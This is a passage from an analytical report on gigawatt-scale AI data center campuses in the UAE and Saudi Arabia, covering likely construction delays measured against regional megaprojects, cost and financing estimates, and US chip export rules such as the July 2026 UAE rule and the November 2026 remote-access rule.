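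Neom, the development on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, has the most mixed record. The Line was to be a city 170 km long that would eventually house 9 million people. By 2024 its planners had cut the part due by 2030 to 2.4 km, and in 2025 Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund suspended work on it. Neom's mountain resort, Trojena, was supposed to host the 2029 Asian Winter Games, but the organisers moved the Games to Kazakhstan. Neom's hydrogen plant, in the same desert and partly owned by the same owner, is nearly finished.

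### What the failures have in common

The three cities needed very many people and companies to move there, and few had agreed to before construction began. Governments could pay for roads and buildings, but they couldn't order anyone to live there. King Abdullah Economic City does have a busy port, because shipping lines had a use for it whether or not the city filled up.

The electricity and water plants had a buyer from the start. In Abu Dhabi, developers borrow against the state buyer's long contracts and earn nothing until their plants run, so both sides have a strong reason to finish. Neom's hydrogen plant has a similar contract with Air Products, an American company and part-owner of the plant, which takes all its output for 30 years. This may be why the owners kept building the plant while work on The Line stopped.

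Some delays had causes other than a missing customer. Barakah had government backing and a country that needed the power, but it was still four years late, mainly because it was new and complicated. Jeddah Tower had trouble with its backers and builder. Work stopped in early 2018, a few months after the Saudi authorities detained the tower's main investor and the contractor's chairman in an anti-corruption campaign, and didn't restart in earnest until 2025.

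A contracted buyer seems to make a project much more likely to reach its full size, while a familiar design seems to keep it close to schedule. The two effects are hard to separate because there are so few cases and most of the projects with buyers also used standard designs. Funding also mattered, since Saudi budget cuts hit The Line harder than projects with outside lenders.

### Which group an AI campus belongs to

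Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, has most of the advantages of a power plant. It has a named user, OpenAI, and consists of ten similar 100 MW buildings. With six of them finished, the campus could run 600 MW of chips, whereas Flyvbjerg points out that a dam or a reactor is useless even when it is 95% complete. A delay to the last few buildings would therefore limit the largest training run but not leave the site idle.

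But OpenAI's commitment may be weaker than a utility's. Electricity from a gas plant will still be useful in 25 years, whereas AI chips lose much of their value within a few. OpenAI has also withdrawn from a campus before, at Narvik. And unlike the power plants in the table, an AI campus needs a continuing supply of chips, which a foreign government can cut off.

The remaining 4 GW in Abu Dhabi and most of the 6 GW campus at Al-Saad in Saudi Arabia look more like the early plans for the cities. Their sponsors have set aside land and announced a final size in the hope that customers will come. Such announcements are now common well beyond the Gulf. According to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026), analysts rate only a small share of the AI data centers announced in 2025 as highly likely to reach construction.

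A gigawatt AI campus is easier to fill than a new city, because one tenant can take all of it and AI companies badly want more computing, while a city has to persuade hundreds of thousands of people to come. The half-empty cities are also attracting data centers. Khazna has started one in Masdar City, according to MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* (2025), and Humain and DataVolt are building at Neom's industrial city. Both sites are small, but they have customers that the original plans lacked.

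### Khazna's data center in Ajman

Khazna's building in Ajman, north of Dubai, is the closest precedent for the Abu Dhabi campus. It has the same developer and the same 100 MW of IT power as each building at Stargate UAE, and it is also for AI. In October 2024 Khazna said that it had broken ground and would finish in 15 months, according to Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW*. That meant January 2026. Khazna was still preparing to deliver the building in December 2026, as Nagraj reports. If it does so by the end of the month, the project will have taken about 26 months:

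26 months ÷ 15 months ≈ 1.73

This is an overrun of 73%, or 11 months. Epoch AI puts the delay at more than a year. The difference may come from the date from which the delay is counted, since Jain's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* gives the original deadline as the third quarter of 2025.

The actual overrun could be larger. Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi* reported in 2025 that the December 2026 date covered only the initial phase, which Jain puts at 30 MW. Nagraj describes the building about to open as a 100 MW data center, but that is its full capacity, which may not all be running on the first day.

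The war with Iran can't explain most of the delay, because Khazna had already moved the date to December 2026 by about the spring of 2025. The steel frame was up by then, so the builders were making progress and the original 15-month schedule was probably too short. The new date has roughly held since, even through the war, so Khazna's later schedules may be more reliable than its first one.

Inexperience is only part of the explanation. Khazna already ran about 30 data centers in the UAE, but Ajman was its first building designed for AI, with liquid cooling and much more power than usual. DLA Piper's *Data Centres* (2025), a law firm's guide to building in the Middle East, lists design revisions and labour constraints among the usual problems. Both are likely with a new kind of building.

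Khazna then built two 100 MW buildings at the Abu Dhabi campus in 18 months, about 30% less time than Ajman will have taken. The comparison slightly overstates the campus's speed, since those buildings have yet to go through commissioning. Even so, Flyvbjerg's theory predicts such a speedup when a builder repeats a design. In November 2025 Epoch AI judged that the two buildings were three to six months behind Ajman but catching up, and both sites have now reached their final stages at about the same time.

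### How late a 1 GW or 5 GW campus might be

In October 2025, Khazna's chief executive set a target of three years for the first gigawatt, or October 2028. The table applies the overruns of other projects to that schedule.

| Overrun | Based on | First gigawatt opens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Khazna's target | October 2028 |
| 34% | Ansar's average for data centers, and Barakah | October 2029 |
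| 73% | Ajman | December 2030 |

Ansar's average and Barakah give the same percentage by coincidence. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi suggest a slightly earlier date than either. If those buildings start operating in February 2027, they will have taken about 20 months from land clearing instead of the planned 16, an overrun of 25%. With the same overrun, the full gigawatt would be running in mid-2029.

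Applying Ajman's overrun to Stargate UAE is probably too pessimistic. Ajman's 15-month schedule left very little room for error on a new type of building, while Stargate UAE has more room because it allows three years for eight more copies of an existing design. But Khazna has already used 14 of its 36 months and was still preparing to start the next phase in December 2026. The central estimate, based on the number of buildings and their likely start dates, was early 2029. The record of comparable projects suggests moving it to about the middle of 2029, with a reasonable range from late 2028 to the end of 2030.

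The schedule for Humain's first 100 MW building at Al-Saad should get at least the same correction. If an 18-month build starts in early 2027 and runs 34% over, it will finish in early 2029 instead of the second half of 2028. The delay could be longer, because Humain has built much less than Khazna and SemiAnalysis' examples suggest that new developers are later than average.

For the full 5 GW in Abu Dhabi, nobody can calculate a delay, because the sponsors never gave a date. It makes more sense to ask how much of it will exist. At the rate at which Amazon expanded New Carlisle, about 510 MW in nine months, the other 4 GW would take:

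4,000 MW ÷ 680 MW a year ≈ 6 years

With a 34% overrun, it would take about eight years. If tenants signed up in 2027 and construction began in 2028, the campus would be finished around 2036. Several tenants building at the same time could shorten this by years. But the government is already planning to spread the later phases over several sites, and, as with the cities, a plan without customers can easily shrink. Most likely, no single site in the UAE will ever reach 5 GW, though a second gigawatt beside the first is quite plausible once a tenant commits to it.

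These forecasts rest on thin evidence. Ansar's 34% comes without a sample size and probably describes mostly ordinary data centers, which are far smaller than a gigawatt. Ajman is a single building. The ten Gulf projects with promised and actual dates are a selection of well-known cases, and spectacular failures such as The Line get more attention than power plants that open quietly. All five completed plants reached their full size, but that could partly be luck. If a third of such projects failed, five in a row would still succeed about 13% of the time:

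(2/3)^5 ≈ 0.13

Only one of the ten projects clearly met its date and none finished early, so a forecast that takes a sponsor's date as the midpoint is probably too optimistic. The sample is much less useful for deciding whether to add six months or two years. It also includes few projects built during a war and none that depended on a steady supply of American chips.

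## Who pays for gigawatt campuses in the Gulf

State-controlled companies will probably pay most of the upfront cost of the largest Gulf campuses, then earn it back by renting them to American AI companies. The UAE can afford this for the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI expects to cost $37.9 billion. At that price, the full 5 GW would cost around $190 billion, and by 2026 both G42 and Humain were looking for outside money.

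### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site it tracks, so its estimate doesn't use prices from Abu Dhabi. For each gigawatt of IT power, it allows $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. In a more detailed model that gives the same total, Epoch AI uses average American prices and assumes all the power comes from the grid. The total therefore includes substations but not power stations.

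Humain's first buildings at Al-Saad and Neom should cost about $10 billion per gigawatt, which seems about right for the Gulf. Developers of five American sites for the AI company Anthropic borrowed $15.2 billion for 1,428 MW, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt, excluding any money of their own.

Firm power for 1 GW of IT power would add about $1.1 billion, or 3%, to Epoch AI's figure if it came from a new gas plant like Taweelah C. New solar panels and batteries would add about $8.5 billion, or 22%.

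The sponsors give a lower total. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, said in January 2026 that Stargate UAE would cost more than $30 billion, according to The National (2026). Capacity's *UAE’s Stargate AI data centre project to cost over $30bn* (2026) gives the same figure for a 5 GW project, but that works out to $6 billion per gigawatt, which wouldn't pay for the buildings. For 1 GW, $30 billion is about a fifth below Epoch AI's estimate. The two would match if the gigawatt included cooling, since Epoch AI puts the typical cost per gigawatt of facility power at $30 billion. But the sponsors appear to mean IT power, so the minister may have given a round minimum.

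Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate by five gives:

5 × $37.9 billion ≈ $190 billion

This is only a rough guide, partly because estimates of the cost of one gigawatt vary widely. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50 to 60 billion from Nvidia. The manufacturer Foxconn expects a gigawatt with Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Epoch AI's figure was $44 billion in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The range for 5 GW is therefore about $175 to 300 billion. If the 5 GW is total supply, about 3.6 GW would be left for the computers, and the total at Epoch AI's price would be $135 billion.

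The chips would also need replacing. If the last gigawatt opens in the mid-2030s, the chips in the first will be old by then, and replacing them would cost another $26 billion at today's prices. Epoch AI calculates that a 1 GW campus costs about $13 billion a year to own and run if the computing equipment lasts three years, but $7 billion if it lasts seven.

### Who pays for each part

The partners in Stargate UAE haven't published their contracts, so the payers in the table are partly inferred from their roles.

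| Part of a 1 GW campus | Cost | Likely payer | If the tenant leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servers and networking | $26 billion | G42, perhaps with Oracle | The owner needs a new user quickly, because chips lose value |
| Buildings, land and substations | $12 billion | Mostly G42, through Khazna | Buildings earn nothing until a new tenant arrives |
| Power stations | $1.1 to 8.5 billion | Power developers and their banks | EWEC still pays, but can sell the power to others |

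OpenAI, as the tenant, would mainly pay rent. The length of its commitment matters a great deal, because lenders want to know that the rent will cover their loans.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows how American projects handle this risk. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and lease them for five years to Anthropic, whose rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which benefits from the chip sales, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last. They charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

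In Abu Dhabi, G42 would probably bear much of this risk itself. Epoch AI's model spreads the capital cost over the life of the equipment, including a return for investors. It charges 24% of the cost of servers and networking each year, and 13% of the cost of buildings. For a campus with no tenant, the owners would fail to recover:

$26 billion × 0.24 + $12 billion × 0.13 ≈ $7.8 billion a year

The owner of the chips would pay about $6.2 billion of that. If Oracle owned them, G42's share would be about $1.6 billion a year.

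OpenAI could leave Narvik easily because it hadn't signed anything. A tenant with a signed lease can't leave as easily, but even a long lease would be worth less if OpenAI ran short of money. G42 could probably find another user for 100 MW, as Nscale did in Norway. Replacing a tenant for a gigawatt would be harder, though AI companies' demand for computing makes a long vacancy unlikely for now.

### Saudi Arabia looks beyond its sovereign fund

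The Public Investment Fund (PIF) has about $900 billion and has paid for most of Humain's growth so far. Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the fund now wants its companies to take less of its money.

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, aims to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Davis thinks a listing would make borrowing cheaper for Humain, but investors would be buying in before the company has done most of its spending.

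Humain wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund from Saudi and foreign investors. TMTPost's *沙特人工智能企业Humain寻求设立25亿美元数据中心基金* reports that the fund would help finance the 250 MW project with the contractor MIS, and that the project could later grow to 1 GW. At $10 million per megawatt, the fund could pay for the buildings but not the chips.

The largest new sum has come from Aramco, the state oil company. It bought 49% of Humain and is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets, according to Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. PIF keeps the other 51%. The announcement also gives Humain a target of 3 GW by 2030, up from the 1.9 GW it quoted in September. At Epoch AI's price, 3 GW would cost $114 billion, about 2% of which Aramco's cash would cover.

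Humain also plans a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more. The fund will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employ people in the country. This could bring the data centers more customers, but Humain would in effect be giving some of them the money they pay for computing.

### What the November loans pay for

In November 2026 Humain signed two loans worth up to $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund, whose chairman is the Saudi economy minister. According to Nexithon Technologies, up to $373 million is for grid works sized for 1 GW of IT power, and up to $293 million is for chips that will use about 25 MW.

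The chip loan comes to $11.7 million per megawatt, less than half of the $26 million that Epoch AI allows for servers and networking. Humain would therefore have to find roughly another $360 million, which Aramco's cash could easily cover. Equipping a gigawatt on the same terms would take 40 such loans, or almost $12 billion, and Humain would have to find more than that itself.

A builder would normally start with the grid even if chips were the main problem, because grid works take years and cost little, in this case about 1% of the price of a 1 GW campus, while chips are expensive and lose value in storage. And if Humain never uses the full gigawatt, the utility may still be able to use the substations for other customers. This is a simpler explanation of the split than Nexithon Technologies' view that it is a bet on grid connections becoming scarcer than chips.

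The loans are the first under a framework the two sides announced in January, which covered up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). They make the first stage of a large campus more likely but commit very little money to the rest.

### G42's search for American owners

Signs of strain are weaker in the UAE. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported first that G42 had held exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars, then that it might sell a majority stake to American companies. AGBI describes both G42's and Humain's plans as early-stage.

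G42 already has American shareholders. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* lists Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and the private equity firm Silver Lake, alongside the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala. The main reason for selling a majority seems to be keeping access to American chips after April 2027, so the talks don't show that Abu Dhabi is short of cash. A new owner could still pay a large part of the bill.

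Abu Dhabi was interested in outside money before this problem arose. In August 2025 MGX was considering raising up to $25 billion from other investors, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi's MGX could raise up to $25 billion for AI fund* (2025). EnterpriseAM's *MGX is reportedly eyeing USD 25 bn in external investments* notes that Abu Dhabi's state-owned companies rarely seek outside investment. Even a government with very large funds may not want so much of its wealth in chips that will be obsolete in a few years.

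### The promise to match spending in America

The UAE has also promised to pay for data centers in the United States. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, said in May 2025 that the UAE would fund American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE", as IEEE ComSoc reported. The UAE repeated its commitment to make matching investments when Washington eased its export rules in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

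Taken literally, the promise doubles the cost of every gigawatt. A 5 GW campus and the matching American investment would together cost about $380 billion, roughly equal to Mubadala's total assets, which TNW puts at $385 billion. The UAE could spend much less if it can count the full value of projects in which it owns a small share and banks lend most of the money. MGX was already an investor in OpenAI's American Stargate project when Sacks described the deal. Neither he nor the Bureau said how the two governments would count such investments or when the UAE had to make them.

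The promise doesn't limit the size of any single site in the UAE, but it does mean the UAE will help finance the American campuses that its own would have to be larger than to rank as the largest.

### The war and Gulf revenue

War in the Gulf can raise the price of oil while reducing the amount producers can ship, so their revenue can rise or fall. If a country's exports fell by 30%, the price would have to rise by 43% to keep revenue the same. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send some of their oil through pipelines that avoid the Strait of Hormuz, but Kuwait and Qatar have no such route, so a long disruption would probably hurt those two more. All four countries also have to pay for air defence and repairs.

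Gulf companies started looking for outside money before the war. MGX was considering its fund six months before the fighting began, and Amin announced his plan to list Humain four months before. PIF had also suspended work on The Line in 2025. Lower oil revenue could add to the financial pressure, but banks were still lending to large Emirati power projects in July and November 2026.

### Does state money remove the limit?

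In 2025 SemiAnalysis argued that Gulf money could keep the AI build-out going when American projects had become too large for even the richest technology companies to fund alone. It said Gulf investors had a huge advantage because their capital was so cheap.

A Gulf state could help a tenant about as much with a cheap loan as with free electricity. At the American electricity price in Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW campus spends about $590 million a year on power. Cutting the interest rate on $38 billion by 1.5 percentage points would save about $570 million a year. But PIF's new discipline and Humain's planned listing suggest that Saudi Arabia, at least, wants its AI company to raise money on ordinary commercial terms.

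It is also unclear how badly American companies need the help. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in the AI build-out. According to *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of five big American technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But investors committed nearly $50 billion of debt, more than the whole cost of Stargate UAE, to an expansion that Anthropic had announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main limit in the near term. The Anthropic deals are good evidence for this, although they depended on Google and Broadcom to share the risk.

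State money is most useful before a tenant has signed, when private lenders are reluctant to pay for substations and buildings. It probably removes the financing limit for the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. For the other 4 GW, the UAE needs tenants more than cash, and a tenant willing to sign a long lease could also get a campus financed in Texas.

In Saudi Arabia, Humain is unlikely to have the money for 3 GW by 2030 without much more from PIF or its customers. Aramco's cash, the November loans and the planned $2.5 billion fund add up to less than $6 billion, while the buildings for 3 GW would cost about $30 billion. PIF could put in more, and customers such as Amazon and xAI might bring their own chips.

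## American export rules for the chips

Eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, can bring AI chips into the UAE without a licence, under a rule that sets no limit on the number. G42 can do the same until 6 April 2027. Exports to Saudi Arabia still need licences, and Humain's one known large approval covers enough chips to fill about 70 to 110 MW of data centre capacity. Exports to ordinary customers in Norway, Canada and France need no licence.

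### How BIS decides what needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can require an export licence because of the chip itself, its destination, its recipient or its use.

For the chip, BIS mainly uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100:

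1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,840 TPP

BIS's strictest category starts at a total processing performance of 4,800, and the chips that leading developers use for training score well above that. The category also covers servers built from these chips, and a second category covers somewhat weaker chips. Items in both categories are called advanced computing items.

The controls apply outside the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but BIS regulates chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Moving these chips from one foreign country to another, or transferring them to a new user in the same country, can require a licence.

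BIS sorts destination countries into Country Groups. Group A:5 gets the most favourable treatment. The D groups are for countries that raise specific concerns, such as national security (D:1), missile technology (D:4) or an American arms embargo (D:5), and a country can be in several groups at once. BIS requires licences for leading AI chips going to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless they are also in A:5 or A:6, a smaller group of partners. The Gulf states came under the AI chip controls because they were already in D:4 over concerns about missiles.

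The recipient matters because a Chinese company could otherwise avoid the licence requirement by putting its chips in Norway. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement applies to such companies everywhere outside the United States. It covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.

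BIS also restricts some uses, such as weapons programmes, whoever the recipient is. But until November 2026, its rules mostly did not cover renting out computing over the internet.

### From country caps to company approvals

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule that would have made a gigawatt campus in the Gulf almost impossible. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, let 18 close allies buy freely, including Norway, Canada and France. It capped most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and even Iceland, at roughly 50,000 H100s' worth of computing through 2027. The Stargate campus at Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so the cap for a whole country would have been:

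50,000 ÷ 1,240 ≈ 40 MW

Companies could have applied for special status to exceed the caps. A local company could have reached about 320,000 advanced chips, or roughly 260 MW if each counted as one H100. A large American cloud company could have put at most 7% of its AI computing in any one capped country. To have 1 GW in the UAE, it would have needed about 14 GW worldwide, slightly more than SpaceX plans to have in 2027.

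On 13 May 2025, two days before the US and UAE presidents unveiled the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The rule's caps on chip exports therefore no longer applied, but exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences because both countries were in Country Group D:4 of the US export regulations.

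Reuters reported that month that the United States and the UAE had a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. G42's first big approval came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, about a third of G42's reported annual share.

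### Turning a chip quota into megawatts

Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia, for up to 84 MW and about 27,000 chips, gives one way to convert these quotas:

84 MW ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kW per chip

Most of that plan is for Vera Rubin chips. TrendForce's estimate of 140 kW for a system of 72 GB300s works out to 1.9 kW per chip, which is lower partly because it excludes equipment outside the rack.

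| Chips | At 1.9 kW each (GB300) | At 3.1 kW each (mostly Vera Rubin) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35,000 | 68 MW | 110 MW |
| 100,000 | 190 MW | 310 MW |
| 500,000 | 970 MW | 1,560 MW |

The lower figure suits the November 2025 approvals, since they named GB300s. The higher one is probably better for chips delivered from 2027 on.

Under the reported deal for 500,000 chips a year, the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus would have taken three to five years to fill, about as fast as its sponsors might have hoped. G42's share alone would have taken just as long to fill the first gigawatt.

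The effect of a quota also depends on whether it counts chips or computing power. A fixed number of chips provides more computing power with each new generation. But the November 2025 approvals were for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. If BIS measures equivalence by computing power, the approval would cover only 17,500 chips that are twice as fast, or about 54 MW at 3.1 kW each. Humain's 84 MW plan might then already exceed its approval.

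### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* took effect on 10 July 2026. It first moves the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 and into A:5. That move would have ended the destination-based licence requirement for AI chips for almost any other country, but it did not do so for the UAE.

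BIS made an exception for the UAE by keeping the licence requirement for both the strongest chips and the weaker category, unless the final recipient and all end users are approved entities. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) therefore objects to press reports that called advanced computing hardware licence-free for the whole country, since only a short list of organisations can receive it without a licence.

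The table shows how the rule treats each kind of recipient. Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is a separate exception for other sensitive goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding a data center.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | STA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
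| G42 (including G42 Cloud) and Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX | Licence, which BIS intends to review favourably | No |
| Everyone else | Licence, or an application to join the list | Only if approved |

The approval for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors, so MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor, still needs licences. Without this limit, the government could have bought chips for almost any Emirati project through a company it controls.

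G42's subsidiary Khazna isn't on the list either. BIS extended its approval to the American companies' subsidiaries but not to G42's, except for the cloud business it named. Khazna can presumably still construct the buildings and supply power and cooling, as long as G42, Oracle or OpenAI receives and uses the chips. Companies that only buy the chips or handle them in transit don't need to be on the list.

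Anthropic is missing too, so it couldn't send its own chips to Abu Dhabi without a licence or BIS's approval. Whether it could rent chips there from Oracle or G42 is less clear. The rule requires approval for every end user, and the general definition of an end user covers whoever receives and ultimately uses an item. But BIS for years held that remote access to computing isn't an export, which suggests that someone renting over the internet isn't an end user.

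A company that wants to join the list can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the company the decision within five more days. That is much shorter than the year and a half it took to build the first 200 MW, so a new American tenant for the other 4 GW probably wouldn't wait long for permission.

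The approvals don't override the controls on particular uses and users. For example, a listed company would still need a licence to supply chips for a restricted weapons programme.

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, though the May 2025 agreement between the two governments, which it cites, may still include an annual limit. For the listed companies, the published rules have therefore gone from a limit of tens or hundreds of megawatts to no limit on campus size in about 18 months.

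The change mainly helps developers by letting them order chips for a building that won't open for two years without wondering whether a licence will arrive. It hardly reduces paperwork. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, saving applicants a total of $950.

But that certainty depends on BIS keeping the rule in place. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let BIS put the rule into effect immediately, without asking for public comments. BIS could presumably withdraw the approvals in the same way, a risk that a gigawatt campus in Texas doesn't carry.

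### G42's deadline of April 2027

The rule gives G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company, about nine months to become American companies. If they haven't done so by 6 April 2027, they must apply to stay on the list. Under a slightly stricter note to the list, their approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS announces otherwise. So even if G42 completes a sale to American investors in time, it should probably get BIS to confirm its status before relying on it. Applying by 2 March would leave time for the full 35 days of review and notice.

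BIS didn't say what makes a company American. Its other rules usually depend on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. If BIS applies that test here, selling a majority of G42 to a single American company might make it count as American, but selling the same shares to several American funds might not, because G42 would still have its headquarters in Abu Dhabi and no American parent.

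The deadline affects the first 200 MW much less than the rest of the campus. The first two buildings have room for about 100,000 GB300s, and G42 can import that many before April if Nvidia can supply them. The buildings for the other 800 MW won't be ready until 2028 or later, which is too far off to buy their chips now. At 3.1 kW per chip, those buildings would need about 260,000 chips, which G42 would still need to import after its approval expires.

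Oracle and OpenAI could buy those chips instead, because their approvals have no expiry date. That would change who owns and pays for the hardware, but not how large the campus could be. Missing the deadline would therefore be a serious problem for G42 but a smaller one for Stargate UAE, as long as its American partners are willing to spend more.

### What the November 2026 rule requires of data centers abroad

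Before November, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced chips could often rent them in another country. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, as BIS (2026) acknowledges in its press release. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order.

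BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data center, wherever it is, if the exporter knows that the data center will provide a significant amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS will decide each application on its merits. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H100s, that is:

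12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold of 760 H100-equivalents is very low for a large campus. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, that many need about 0.6 MW, and they are about 0.04% of the computing that Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE. A Gulf campus therefore can't make much money from Chinese customers without an American licence.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing at linked data centers, meaning sites that share resources and work as a single system. A campus built for large training runs would be an obvious example.

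The rule also applies if a data center changes its customers later. Suppose a Saudi operator imports 5,000 chips for local businesses and then rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company's office in Riyadh. The operator would need a licence for the new use, even though the chips never left the building and the customer is in the same city, because the rule depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters.

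Data centers that were already providing this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user or online shopper sees next.

Exporters and data centers now have to investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. That should be easy for a campus with one tenant, such as OpenAI, but it is harder for a company like Humain, which wants to rent computing power to many customers around the world.

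BIS also threatens to move countries that tolerate evasion into a less favourable Country Group, require new chip licences or restrict their exports to the United States. The UAE has the most to lose because it has just received A:5 status.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries outside the Gulf where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on to others: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported. The first monthly reporting cycle began on 1 December, according to an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

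The rule covers data centers anywhere, including Norway and Abu Dhabi, if they serve companies from countries under American arms embargoes. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes it as restricting data centers located in those countries. The article also applies the 90-day period to pending chip sales, but the period is for data centers that already had customers from those countries. The Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Arab News, 2026) correctly focuses on remote access through data centers overseas.

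Gayed presents the rule mainly as deregulation because it also formally repeals the diffusion rule, including its country caps and its licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS had never enforced either provision, so the repeal changes little in practice. However, a company moving a finished model out of an Abu Dhabi data center won't have to deal with a special export category for its weights.

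The list of approved entities almost certainly still applies to the UAE after the repeal. BIS had enforced the UAE's chip controls partly through a worldwide licence requirement that the November rule replaced, but it says the new licences come "in addition to the current license requirements".

The rule could still change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies challenge the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites. The firm also says some of BIS's statements about earlier Chinese use of foreign data centers can be contested, so operators may argue for some time over whether past arrangements were legal.

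### Where the other hosts stand

Saudi Arabia hasn't received an upgrade like the UAE's. The January 2026 tables on the website CustomsMobile list it in Country Group B, which makes some licence exceptions available for less sensitive goods. But Saudi Arabia is also in Country Group D:4, and the November rule restores the written licence requirement for that group.

| Host | Main Country Groups | Licence for leading AI chips | Known limit on numbers |
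| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | A:5, with special conditions | Only for recipients outside the list | None published |
| Saudi Arabia | B and D:4 | Yes | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | B and D:4 | Yes | – |
| Norway, Sweden, Finland, Iceland | A:5 | No | None |
| Canada, France | A:5 | No | None |
| China, including Inner Mongolia | D:1, D:4 and D:5 | Yes | Depends on the licence |

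American companies need licences for Saudi Arabia too, because the exemption in the November rule applies only to the five countries it names. Amazon can therefore send chips to its own data center in Malaysia without a licence, though BIS considers Malaysia a diversion risk, but it needs one for the 150,000 AI chips that it might install in Riyadh. (Some of those would be Amazon's own Trainium chips, which could fall under different thresholds.)

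Humain's plans are much larger than its known approval. For 1.9 GW by 2030, it would need:

1,900 MW ÷ 3.1 kW ≈ 610,000 chips
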